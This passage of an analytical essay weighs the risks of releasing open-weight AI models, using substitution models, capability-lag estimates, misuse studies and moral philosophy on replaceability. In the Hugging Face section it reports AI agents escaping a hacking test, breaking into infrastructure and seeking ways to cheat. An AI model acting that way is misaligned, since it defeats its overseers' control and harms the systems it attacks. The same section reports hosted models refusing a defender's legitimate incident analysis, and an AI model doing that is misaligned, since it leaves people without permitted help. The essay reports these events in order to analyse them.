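The first part is μ's share of the total rate, and the second is the chance that either event happens before the head start ends. With μ at 0.5 and λ at 4, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would do hardly any better. In the baseline, where μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, a six-month head start works 60% of the time, and no head start, however long, can work more than 72% of the time. To do better, the laboratory would have to speed up the defenders or slow down the adversaries.

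Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a real period of this kind. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75.

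Some of this gap was to be expected, since most of the 90-day disclosure periods were still running and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities and 629 known patches, or about 12%. Many of those reports may have been recent, so 12% isn't a final success rate, but it suggests that finding a flaw takes much less time than fixing it. In Commey's formula, μ has to cover the whole process, including the time users take to install the patch.

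Some defenders are much faster than others. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a separate security tool for business customers, people used its publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code instead of going through volunteers. It also expected many other companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, which means λ was high while much of the open-source world was still working through its queue.

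### When open release overtakes control

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less a laboratory gains by keeping control of its model. Commey works out when the gain disappears, using a simplified version in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Let H be the discounted harm adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day, beyond what they could do without it. Control prevents a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of this harm, where λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. It prevents all of H when λ is zero and almost none when λ is very high.

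Now let G be how much worse open release would be than control if adversaries never found a substitute. G includes H and misuse by less skilled people, minus the benefits of openness. Open release becomes the better choice when λ exceeds

λ* = ρG / (H − G)

With H at 3 units, G at 2 and ρ at 0.35, λ* is 0.7 a year, so release is better if adversaries would take less than about 17 months on average to find a substitute. If G is 1, λ* falls to 0.175 a year and the cutoff rises to nearly six years. If G is greater than H, there is no crossover, because casual misuse or irreversible losses make release worse however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If G is negative, release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

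λ* also falls when defenders become more productive by working on the same open model, provided release lets them do more effective work than control does. The difficulty for a laboratory is that it has to estimate all of these quantities, including how soon a group that hides its activities will succeed.

Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version, where harm rises faster than capability. The table gives each policy's welfare score in the baseline, where higher is better, and the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which it came first:

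| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first period, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best defender-first period in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows. At baseline rates, defenders get most of their advantage in the first six months. The rest of the period mainly postpones misuse and the losses that follow once copies can't be recalled.

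All these numbers are illustrative, because Commey chose the values to show how the different effects compete and did not estimate them from data. Publishing with safeguards scores best in 43.6% of the chosen range of assumptions. The shares "carry no probability or confidence interpretation", so this is not the chance that a laboratory should publish. They also change with the range. Controlled access scores best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide.

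How the shares change across each range is more informative than their size. Controlled access comes out ahead in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary substitution and, as expected, in fewer (12.9%) in the fastest. Its share varies more with opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of that range to 38.2% in the highest. A laboratory worried about careless or casual users may therefore have a better case for restriction than one worried about foreign intelligence services, which can probably get a similar model elsewhere.

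The model is also somewhat biased towards openness, because it always gives more open policies larger everyday benefits. Commey varies the size of these benefits but not their order, and calls this fixed order the most consequential structural assumption. Controlled access ranks first in 31.5% of combinations when the benefits are in the lowest quarter of their range, compared with 6.5% when they are in the highest.

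### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, restrictions on AI models hindered a defender during an actual attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company.

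The first disclosure didn't name the models that refused, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The attackers faced no such refusals. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and were looking for information that would help them cheat. Commey notes that OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards at the time.

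This incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender at a bad moment, but much weaker evidence for publishing model weights. The attackers did not use a hosted service with ordinary safeguards, and we have no evidence that another open release would have stopped them. Nobody repeated the analysis without GLM-5.2, so we don't know how much difference the model made. We also can't tell from one incident how often hosted models refuse this kind of work or how quickly a provider could have lifted the block.

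Other remedies don't involve publishing anything. Anthropic had already begun a programme that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Hugging Face itself says the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and Commey points out that an organization could keep such a model private.

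In Commey's terms, Hugging Face found a substitute almost immediately, so the refusals delayed it only slightly. Another developer had already published a suitable model, and Hugging Face had the computers to run it. Many defenders don't have such computers. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run it, far more than a small hospital is likely to own. For defenders with enough hardware, though, access to a model is best-shot, as harm can be. Once one adequate model is public, a second that does the same job on the same machines adds little to their protection.

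## Which model fits the open release of AI model weights

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because it had the computers to run it and staff who knew what to ask. Attackers need the same things. A published model causes harm only if someone obtains it, runs it, tries something harmful and succeeds despite the defenders. A second model may help attackers at one of these stages but not the others. Whether open release is a threshold risk or an additive one therefore depends on which stage currently limits the harm and whether another release would ease that limit.

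### From download to damage

For a given kind of misuse, expected harm is roughly

(people who can run a suitable model) × (attempts per person) × (chance that an attempt works) × (chance that defenders miss it) × (damage per success)

Because the values at each stage are multiplied together, a change in one matters little if another is close to zero. If ten times as many people attempt something that none of them can do, the harm is still zero.

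A model's ability mainly affects the chance that an attempt works. When several models have been released, that chance depends on the best one for the task, because nobody needs the second-best model if the best is just as easy to get. The ability of the best public model for a task is the task's public maximum, and a new model that falls short of it seems to change nothing.

But people can't all use the same models. Each person has a maximum of their own, set by the best model they can afford and know how to operate, so total harm is

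h₁(m₁) + h₂(m₂) + …

where mⱼ is the ability of the best model within person j's reach, and hⱼ(mⱼ) is the expected harm from that person once they have it. The rule is a maximum for each person and a sum over people.

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could. Model A needs a data centre, which only 100 of them can get time on. Each of those 100 has a 10% chance of success with it, so the expected number of successful attacks is 10. Model B is identical to A, and publishing it adds no attacks. Model C is half as good as A but runs on a laptop. The 100 people with data centre access keep using A, but the other 900 now have a 5% chance each. C therefore adds 45 expected attacks, more than four times as many as A, even though it doesn't raise the maximum capability available to the public.

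The number of attacks each release adds also depends on the order of release. If C comes first, it adds 50 attacks and A then adds only 5, for the same total of 55. A's developer could then fairly say that C had halved what A adds, but C's developer can't cite A as proof that C is harmless.

| Stage | Equal ability, equal cost | More capable, equal cost | Weaker but cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model for the task | No change | Rises | No change |
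| Who can afford and operate one | No change | No change | More people |
| Attempts | Hardly any change | More, if new kinds of attack become worth trying | More people trying, and more attempts for the same money |
| Success | Rises only if the models fail at different tasks | Rises for everyone who can run it | Rises for people who had nothing before |
| Defence | Hardly any change | Defenders get a better tool and face new attacks | More defenders can run a model, but they face more attacks |

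### How far gpt-oss raised the public maximum

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b are an unusually detailed attempt to measure what one release adds. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether a malicious user could raise the model to the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful extra help towards making a known biological threat. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. Only the second question bears on whether gpt-oss was redundant, because it compares the model with other open models.

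In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested versions of gpt-oss that they had made as capable as they could in biology or cybersecurity. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. Among open models, it was clearly ahead only on a new troubleshooting test. It was slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and there was no clear difference on long written answers. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528. In cybersecurity it scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

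This is decent evidence that gpt-oss barely raised the public maximum. If anything, the comparison overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to other open models, since OpenAI did not put them through the same treatment. However, OpenAI was judging its own planned release, and some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Wallace and colleagues also admit that they compared models only by test scores, when ease of use might matter too. They concentrated on gpt-oss-120b because it was the more capable of the two models OpenAI was publishing. That is the right choice for measuring the highest capability available to the public, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b may have been the better choice for measuring how many new people could misuse a model, because it needs less hardware.

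They add that a series of releases could bring open models to the High level without any single large step. If ten models in a row each beat the previous best by 3 points, the public maximum rises by 30 points, yet each developer can truthfully say that its release changed little. A policy based on marginal risk has to account for this cumulative increase.

### What a lag measures

Arguments about substitutes often involve estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates the lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

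AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and a model that stalls may lack either hacking ability or the ability to keep a long plan going.

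The research institute Epoch AI also tracks general ability, using an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and looks for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

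A lag indicates how soon somebody is likely to publish the weights of a model about as good as today's best closed model. If the general lag stays at four months, a laboratory at the closed frontier can delay open access to that level of capability by roughly four months at this stage by withholding its weights.

The same figure is a poor guide to whether a particular attacker already has a substitute, because an average can hide large differences between tasks. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older, but in the long attack it fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models. Someone who wants help with a short, well-defined problem may have a substitute while someone planning a long intrusion does not.

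A lag also doesn't indicate how many open models are near the top. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyber tasks when it was released. If its developer, Z.ai, had held it back, the maximum ability available in open models would have stayed lower, but only for a month or two. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July, and The Decoder reports that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, though it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

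We also can't assume that open models will keep lagging behind closed ones as they have in the past. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

### What it costs to run a model

Estimates of the lag between open and closed models compare the best models regardless of price. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, over a hundred times the memory of a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. This helps explain why Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors. Hardly anyone can run the model at home, even though anyone may copy the file.

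Commey therefore counts access to a model like K3 from the date when a person has both the weights and everything else they need to use them. If they can gather these things in parallel, access begins when they get the last one. A would-be attacker who has the weights but no hardware still can't run the model, just as an Anarchia landowner with one low stretch of dyke is still exposed to flooding.

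Renting avoids much of this. Hosting companies run open models on their own machines and charge for use, usually by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A host can in principle watch its customers and refuse them, so an attacker who wants privacy may have to pay for their own or rented hardware instead. For everyone else, open models can be very cheap. These are AISI's cost estimates for one attempt at a long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens:

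| Model | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | about $46 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | 840 |

V4-Pro doesn't get as far as the other models, so 840 attempts with it are not 70 times as useful as 12 with Opus. But on the short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Somebody with many easy jobs would choose V4-Pro even though better models are public. AISI used advertised prices, so real costs may differ.

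Hardware requirements also fall over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. So an ability may become public in a very large model after several months and reach ordinary computers some months later. The smaller models add to the risk by raising the personal maximum of people who could not run the large one, even though the public maximum stays the same.

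### Novices in a biology laboratory

Easier access is dangerous only if the new users can use it to cause harm. In biology, the best evidence is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that usually screen requests. All had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

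Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and even this could be due to chance.

These numbers are too small to rule out a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a factor of 1.32, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 8.7%. More people also finished with AI than without it at 21 of the 22 individual steps that the researchers tracked.

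Skill was the main limit here. The models often suggested wrong materials, and it was hard for novices to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed.

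If several frontier models at once made so little difference, another open model of the same quality would probably have added almost nothing. The trial also gave every participant a laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to find and which model weights can't provide. Few people want to start an epidemic, which also limits the harm, but that is little reassurance when one success could be catastrophic.

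However, the trial is out of date. By Epoch AI's figures, open models had probably reached the general level of those mid-2025 systems by about the end of that year, and they have improved since. At some level of ability, a model may be able to guide a novice through the steps that most of these students failed, including those the trial's models got wrong. The first open model to reach that level would cause most of the harm, as in the threshold model, and later ones of similar cost would add little. Nobody knows where that level is, so developers are in the same position as the Vienna students who had an uncertain target.

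### Exploits at a thousand dollars each

In cybersecurity, open models already do part of the skilled work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in, at roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes were public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users as updates. Epoch AI's researchers may have got better results from the model than a beginner would, but a criminal gang could easily afford $1,000.

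A second model that produces the same exploit adds very little risk, since an exploit is a file that people can copy or sell, but a model that finds a different flaw gives attackers another way into a system. So for finding flaws, the public maximum is a collection of separate maxima, one for each flaw, and two models with equal scores may still pose more risk together than either does alone.

The harm from carrying out the attacks is closer to additive, at least until a patch arrives. If a cheaper model doubles the number of gangs using an exploit, there may be nearly twice as many victims. Once a patch is available, installing it protects a user from all the gangs, whichever model each one used. If twice as many attackers have half as long to work, the number of victims stays about the same. The harm added by a further release therefore depends heavily on how fast people install patches.

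Being able to make many attempts also helps more with some tasks than with others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. They point out that someone searching published code for flaws can fail that often unnoticed, but someone breaking into a live system probably can't. The risk of detection is also a reason to be careful with AISI's long attacks, since the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

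Companies disagree about how much open models help defenders. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign. He replied that he has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". But as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports, he thinks it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells processors that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

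A similar disagreement appears in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They may both be right about different defences. A browser patch spreads like any other file, but a hospital has to test an update on its own equipment and train its staff while still treating patients, so extra attackers matter much more to the hospital.

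### Fraud and other bulk abuse

The public maximum probably stopped being the main limit on fraud some time ago. Current models can easily write a convincing message, and many will comply when asked. CBS News reports that searching Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals somebody has removed, returns more than 8,000 models. Many are presumably near-duplicates or not very good, but one more is still unlikely to let a fraudster write anything new.

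Fraudsters make money from volume, so the cost of an attempt matters more than the quality of the best model. How much a cheaper model helps depends on its share of that cost. Suppose each attempt costs $1, including telephone numbers, stolen accounts and people to move the money. If the model accounts for 40 cents of this, halving its price lets the same budget pay for 25% more attempts. If it accounts for 2 cents, halving its price pays for only 1% more. As models get cheaper, each new release therefore adds less, even though nobody has reached any limit on ability. Once the model is a small part of the cost, the harm depends on how many people want to commit fraud and how many potential victims are left.

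Releases can also save labour, which probably costs more than computing. A model that holds a whole conversation with a victim replaces a call-centre worker, and a later model that does so in a new language opens a new market. The later model would raise the public maximum for that language but might not change a general index at all.

Limits on defenders' capacity can make the harm from extra attempts more than additive. Suppose a bank's staff can check 1,000 suspicious payments a day and currently receive 900. If one release adds 300 a day, 200 go unchecked. If a second release adds another 300, the number unchecked rises to 500. Automatic filters have no such fixed capacity, so this applies best to defences that rely on people's time, such as the work of the open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down.

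All of this rests more on reasoning about costs than on measurement. Researchers would need data on how the volume of fraud responds to the price of models to know whether fraud is still additive or has already reached the limit set by demand.

### Describing the attacker before the release

Whether one model is a substitute for another depends on who is using it, so a developer that wants to call its release redundant has to state which attackers it has in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by James Zhang at Tsinghua University, argues that developers usually leave this vague. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, each with several levels:

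- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology
- organizational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time horizon

Developers would choose the attacker profile before testing so that they can't pick one afterwards to fit the results, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial.

The attributes correspond fairly well to the stages of harm. Money and infrastructure largely determine which models someone can run. Technical skill and knowledge of the field affect how often they succeed, and time affects how often they can try. An organization can combine people who each have only part of what is needed.

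The two main biology studies assume very different attackers. Wallace and colleagues imagined someone with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" for model weights. Hong and colleagues studied novices working alone for eight weeks. Neither study covers a small team with one trained biologist, a modest budget and two years. Such a team might gain more from a cheap model than the attackers in either study.

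Profiles also prevent people from applying a finding to the wrong group. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. This is little evidence of what a lone novice could do with the same model. A state programme that can already get such help elsewhere also gains less from an open release than readers might assume.

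A profile doesn't include the number of people who fit it. That number may not matter much for a catastrophe that a handful of experts could cause, but the risk of fraud depends mostly on it. Commey recommends estimating, for each group, how long it would take to find an adequate substitute and how much ability the release would add, and then counting the users whom public access newly enables. Counting them is probably the hardest part, because there is no record of people who want to do something but can't yet.

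### Redundant copies or a larger pool

One reading of this evidence is that substitutes make each further release nearly harmless. gpt-oss barely raised the public maximum in biology, K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks, and even frontier models made little measurable difference to novices in a laboratory. On this reading, a developer that holds back a model gives up its benefits and prevents almost no harm.

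The other reading is that each cheaper or more convenient release enlarges the pool of people who could cause harm. Its supporters can point to a task that cost $12.50 with a closed model and $0.28 with a model five months newer, and to frontier abilities reaching home computers within a year. They can also reply that the substitutes argument relies on comparisons of test scores, which leave out the differences in cost and ease of use that bring in new people.

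The readings conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different releases. The argument from substitutes is strong for two models with similar abilities and costs, and the threshold model is then a good approximation. That argument is much weaker for a model that makes an existing ability available on a laptop. The larger-pool argument depends on the new users being able to succeed at the task, so it is more convincing today for cyberattacks than for biology. A new open model often changes both ability and cost, so its developer has to estimate the two effects separately.

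The most direct evidence of which effect dominates would be how misuse changes after a release. If attackers only switch from an old model to a new one, the total number of attacks should stay about the same while the old model's share falls. If the new model brings in new attackers, the total should rise and most of the old model's users should keep using it. Many other things affect the number of attacks, so it would also help to compare releases that mainly cut the price with releases that mainly added ability.

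Testers could also report the public maximum at several budgets, such as the best score anyone can get on a laptop or for $100. If new releases rarely raise any of these figures, they are mostly redundant. If they keep raising the laptop figure while the overall maximum stays the same, they are widening access, which a comparison of top scores would not show.

Laboratory trials could give one group a single open model and another group several. If the second group did no better, that would support the substitutes reading for that kind of attacker. But a trial of the complete workflow would need about 2,500 people in each group, over 30 times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 8.7%. Progress through individual steps is easier to measure, but a person who gets further and still fails has not done any harm.

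Counts of known incidents are less informative than they seem. CBS News explains that Anthropic could discover people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" partly because the company oversees the system. Nobody can monitor a model on a private machine in the same way. One would therefore expect few reported attacks with open models whether further releases were harmless or were adding misusers whom nobody can see.

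## The argument that someone else will release it anyway

A developer can defend publishing a dangerous model without claiming that the model is harmless. It can say that if it held back, somebody else would publish one just as dangerous. This replaceability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If this developer holds back, another will release an equivalent.
2. The harm will then be the same.
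3. An act that makes no difference to a harm is not wrong on account of that harm.
4. So the harm gives this developer no reason to hold back.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a premise that is false.

The argument is much older than open-weight models. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas chamber guard could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but Glover thinks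 it is very hard to refute, especially for someone who judges acts by their consequences.

In the debate on open weights, supporters usually pair this argument with a claim about defence. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author is neutral on the issue, sums up what they say about misuse: "bad people will get open weights AI regardless", and good people can use it to defend themselves. The first claim weakens the second as a reason to release. If somebody else will publish an equivalent model regardless, good people will get that one too, so this developer's release adds neither risk nor protection.

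### A prediction that can make itself true

"Will" in the first premise usually means "probably will". If each of four rivals has an independent 50% chance of releasing, the chance that at least one does is 94%. The forecast that somebody else will release is then a good one, but restraint still prevents an average of 6 of the 100 units of harm.

The forecast that someone else will release the technology may also be self-fulfilling. In the release game, all five developers publish if each expects the others to, and each can then truthfully say that the other four would have published without it. The test is whether any developer would publish even if it were sure that nobody else would. If one would, perhaps because it gains more than it loses, the others have good reason to expect a release. Otherwise, the developers are only reacting to one another's expectations.

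Derek Parfit describes a similar trap in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988). Two people who can't communicate each choose A or B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. Parfit thinks they will normally both choose B, because each can see that it is the obvious choice. But if a joker has convinced each of them that the other will choose A, each ought to choose A, and they miss the best outcome, which Parfit blames on the joker. A false but believable rumour that a rival is about to publish could similarly lead developers to publish when they would otherwise have held back.

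One developer's decision can also change what the others do. Glover calls such effects spirals when they repeat, as when falling demand for a currency reduces confidence in it, which reduces demand further. Suppose one developer's restraint lowers each rival's chance of releasing from 50% to 30%. The chance that all four hold back rises to 24%, so restraint is worth 24 units instead of 6. Trying to hold information back can also make others more likely to release it. When the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from explaining the hydrogen bomb, hobbyists became more determined to publish the secret.

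Another reason to doubt that someone else will release the model "regardless" is that governments may forbid it. *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that they will ban open weights after the first serious attack. If so, a rival that would have published in two years may not be allowed to, and a developer that holds back until then may prevent the release instead of just delaying it. But a ban in one country wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, and it would come too late for any model already public.

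### Whether the substitute does the same harm

Even when a rival is certain to publish, a developer may still reduce harm by holding back. Suppose the rival's model would do 80 units of harm and the developer's would do 100, and the total equals the harm of the more dangerous model released. Holding back then prevents 20 units of harm. The rival's model might also come a year later, which gives defenders a year to prepare, or have better safeguards, or need expensive hardware that keeps casual misusers out. "Equivalent" in the first premise therefore has to cover timing, safeguards and hardware requirements as well as the amount of harm.

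A developer that ignores the harm from its release because a rival would cause it anyway should also ignore any benefits that the rival would provide. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines someone who can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If somebody else is certain to save the life, and nobody else can save the arm, the first person should save the arm.

The argument also depends on what the developer would do instead. Glover's scientist could look for more useful research if he turned the job down, whereas his replacement might not have cared about doing useful work. His refusal might also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues. Glover thinks such side effects usually provide very good reasons to refuse, but not always. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other job offers might do more good by accepting. Schummer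 (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, concludes more firmly that chemical weapons research is wrong by both utilitarian and non-utilitarian standards.

### Letting a less careful actor go first

Restraint can increase the expected harm. Suppose a careful developer has kept dangerous biology out of its model's training data, so that the model would do 60 units of harm if released, while a rival's would do 100. As before, the total equals the harm of the most dangerous model released. If the careful developer holds back, the rival has an 80% chance of publishing, so the expected harm is 80 units. If the careful developer publishes and the rival gives up because users already have what they want, the harm is 60 units, which is 20 less than under restraint.

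This depends on how far the careful release puts the rival off:

| Rival's chance of publishing after the careful release | Expected harm if the careful developer publishes | Expected harm if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 80 |
| 50% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% (no effect on the rival) | 92 | 80 |

The careful developer also has to be right that its model will stay safer. If users can retrain the model to restore what is missing, the 60 units may soon become 100. A developer may find it easy to believe that it is the careful one, especially when it stands to gain from publishing. If all five developers publish to get ahead of somebody worse, the least careful model is released too.

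Glover considers a scientist who takes a job in weapons research to keep out a keener candidate, then works as slowly as he can without being fired. Glover doesn't rule this out, but he worries about what years of pretending would do to the scientist's honesty and self-respect. The scientist would also look like a hypocrite if he campaigned against the research, as would a company that publishes dangerous models while asking others not to.

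### Harm that one act is enough to cause

Suppose that a rival will publish and that the harm will be the same either way. Whether the developer has done wrong then depends on the third premise. In Parfit's best-known counterexample, two people shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have done wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. The case has the same structure as the threshold model after two developers have released.

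In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed, this group includes both shooters and leaves out bystanders.

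Another of Parfit's cases shows when someone is not part of the group that caused a harm. X tricks someone into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y should do this and that X is the real murderer, since Y would not have acted if X hadn't used the poison. Likewise, a developer that publishes only because a rival has already published an equally dangerous model is not part of the group. A developer that would have published anyway is part of it, because the harm would have been avoided only if both had held back. The replaceability argument usually comes up before a rival has published, when nobody has yet made the harm unavoidable.

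By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. In the draft, he says that the mistake was his own and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He compares outcomes to a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. When two people's acts are each enough to cause a harm, they are in a flat valley, and neither can reach higher ground alone. He still thinks it can make sense to say they acted wrongly as a pair, but a person deciding what to do has to go by the expected effects of their own act. He adds that it would be hard to be sure a shooting by two people was such a case, since one of them might have missed.

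*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm, a person who joins in has done nothing wrong by that standard, and the fault lies with the others. It argues that a moral theory is in trouble only if people who all follow it correctly can end up causing the harm together. The third premise is therefore easier to defend for one developer surrounded by reckless rivals than as a rule for the whole industry. If five developers all followed it, they could publish everything, and each would have acted correctly given what the other four did.

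Glover uses an argument from the philosopher David Lyons to explain why the reply "What if everyone did that?" is less decisive than it sounds. A full description of the scientist's act is "taking the job when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it". If everyone did that, the amount of weapons research would stay the same. One can insist on a simpler description that leaves out what other people will do, but judging acts that way can lead to disaster. A country that disarmed because it would be good if every country did might be destroyed by one that hadn't.

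### Many small contributions

When each release adds its own harm, the third premise may be true without helping the developer, because the developer's release still makes a difference, though it may be hard to notice. Glover illustrates this with 100 armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty about doing it again, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides he has done no harm, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

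Glover answers with a principle of divisibility. If 100 similar acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. He applies this only where harm is a matter of degree, as when each heater left on makes a power shortage slightly longer. He treats elections differently, because a candidate who wins by one vote has won completely and a vote that doesn't change the result has no direct effect. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, gives his names for the two kinds of limit, "discrimination thresholds" for his bean example and "absolute thresholds" for elections.

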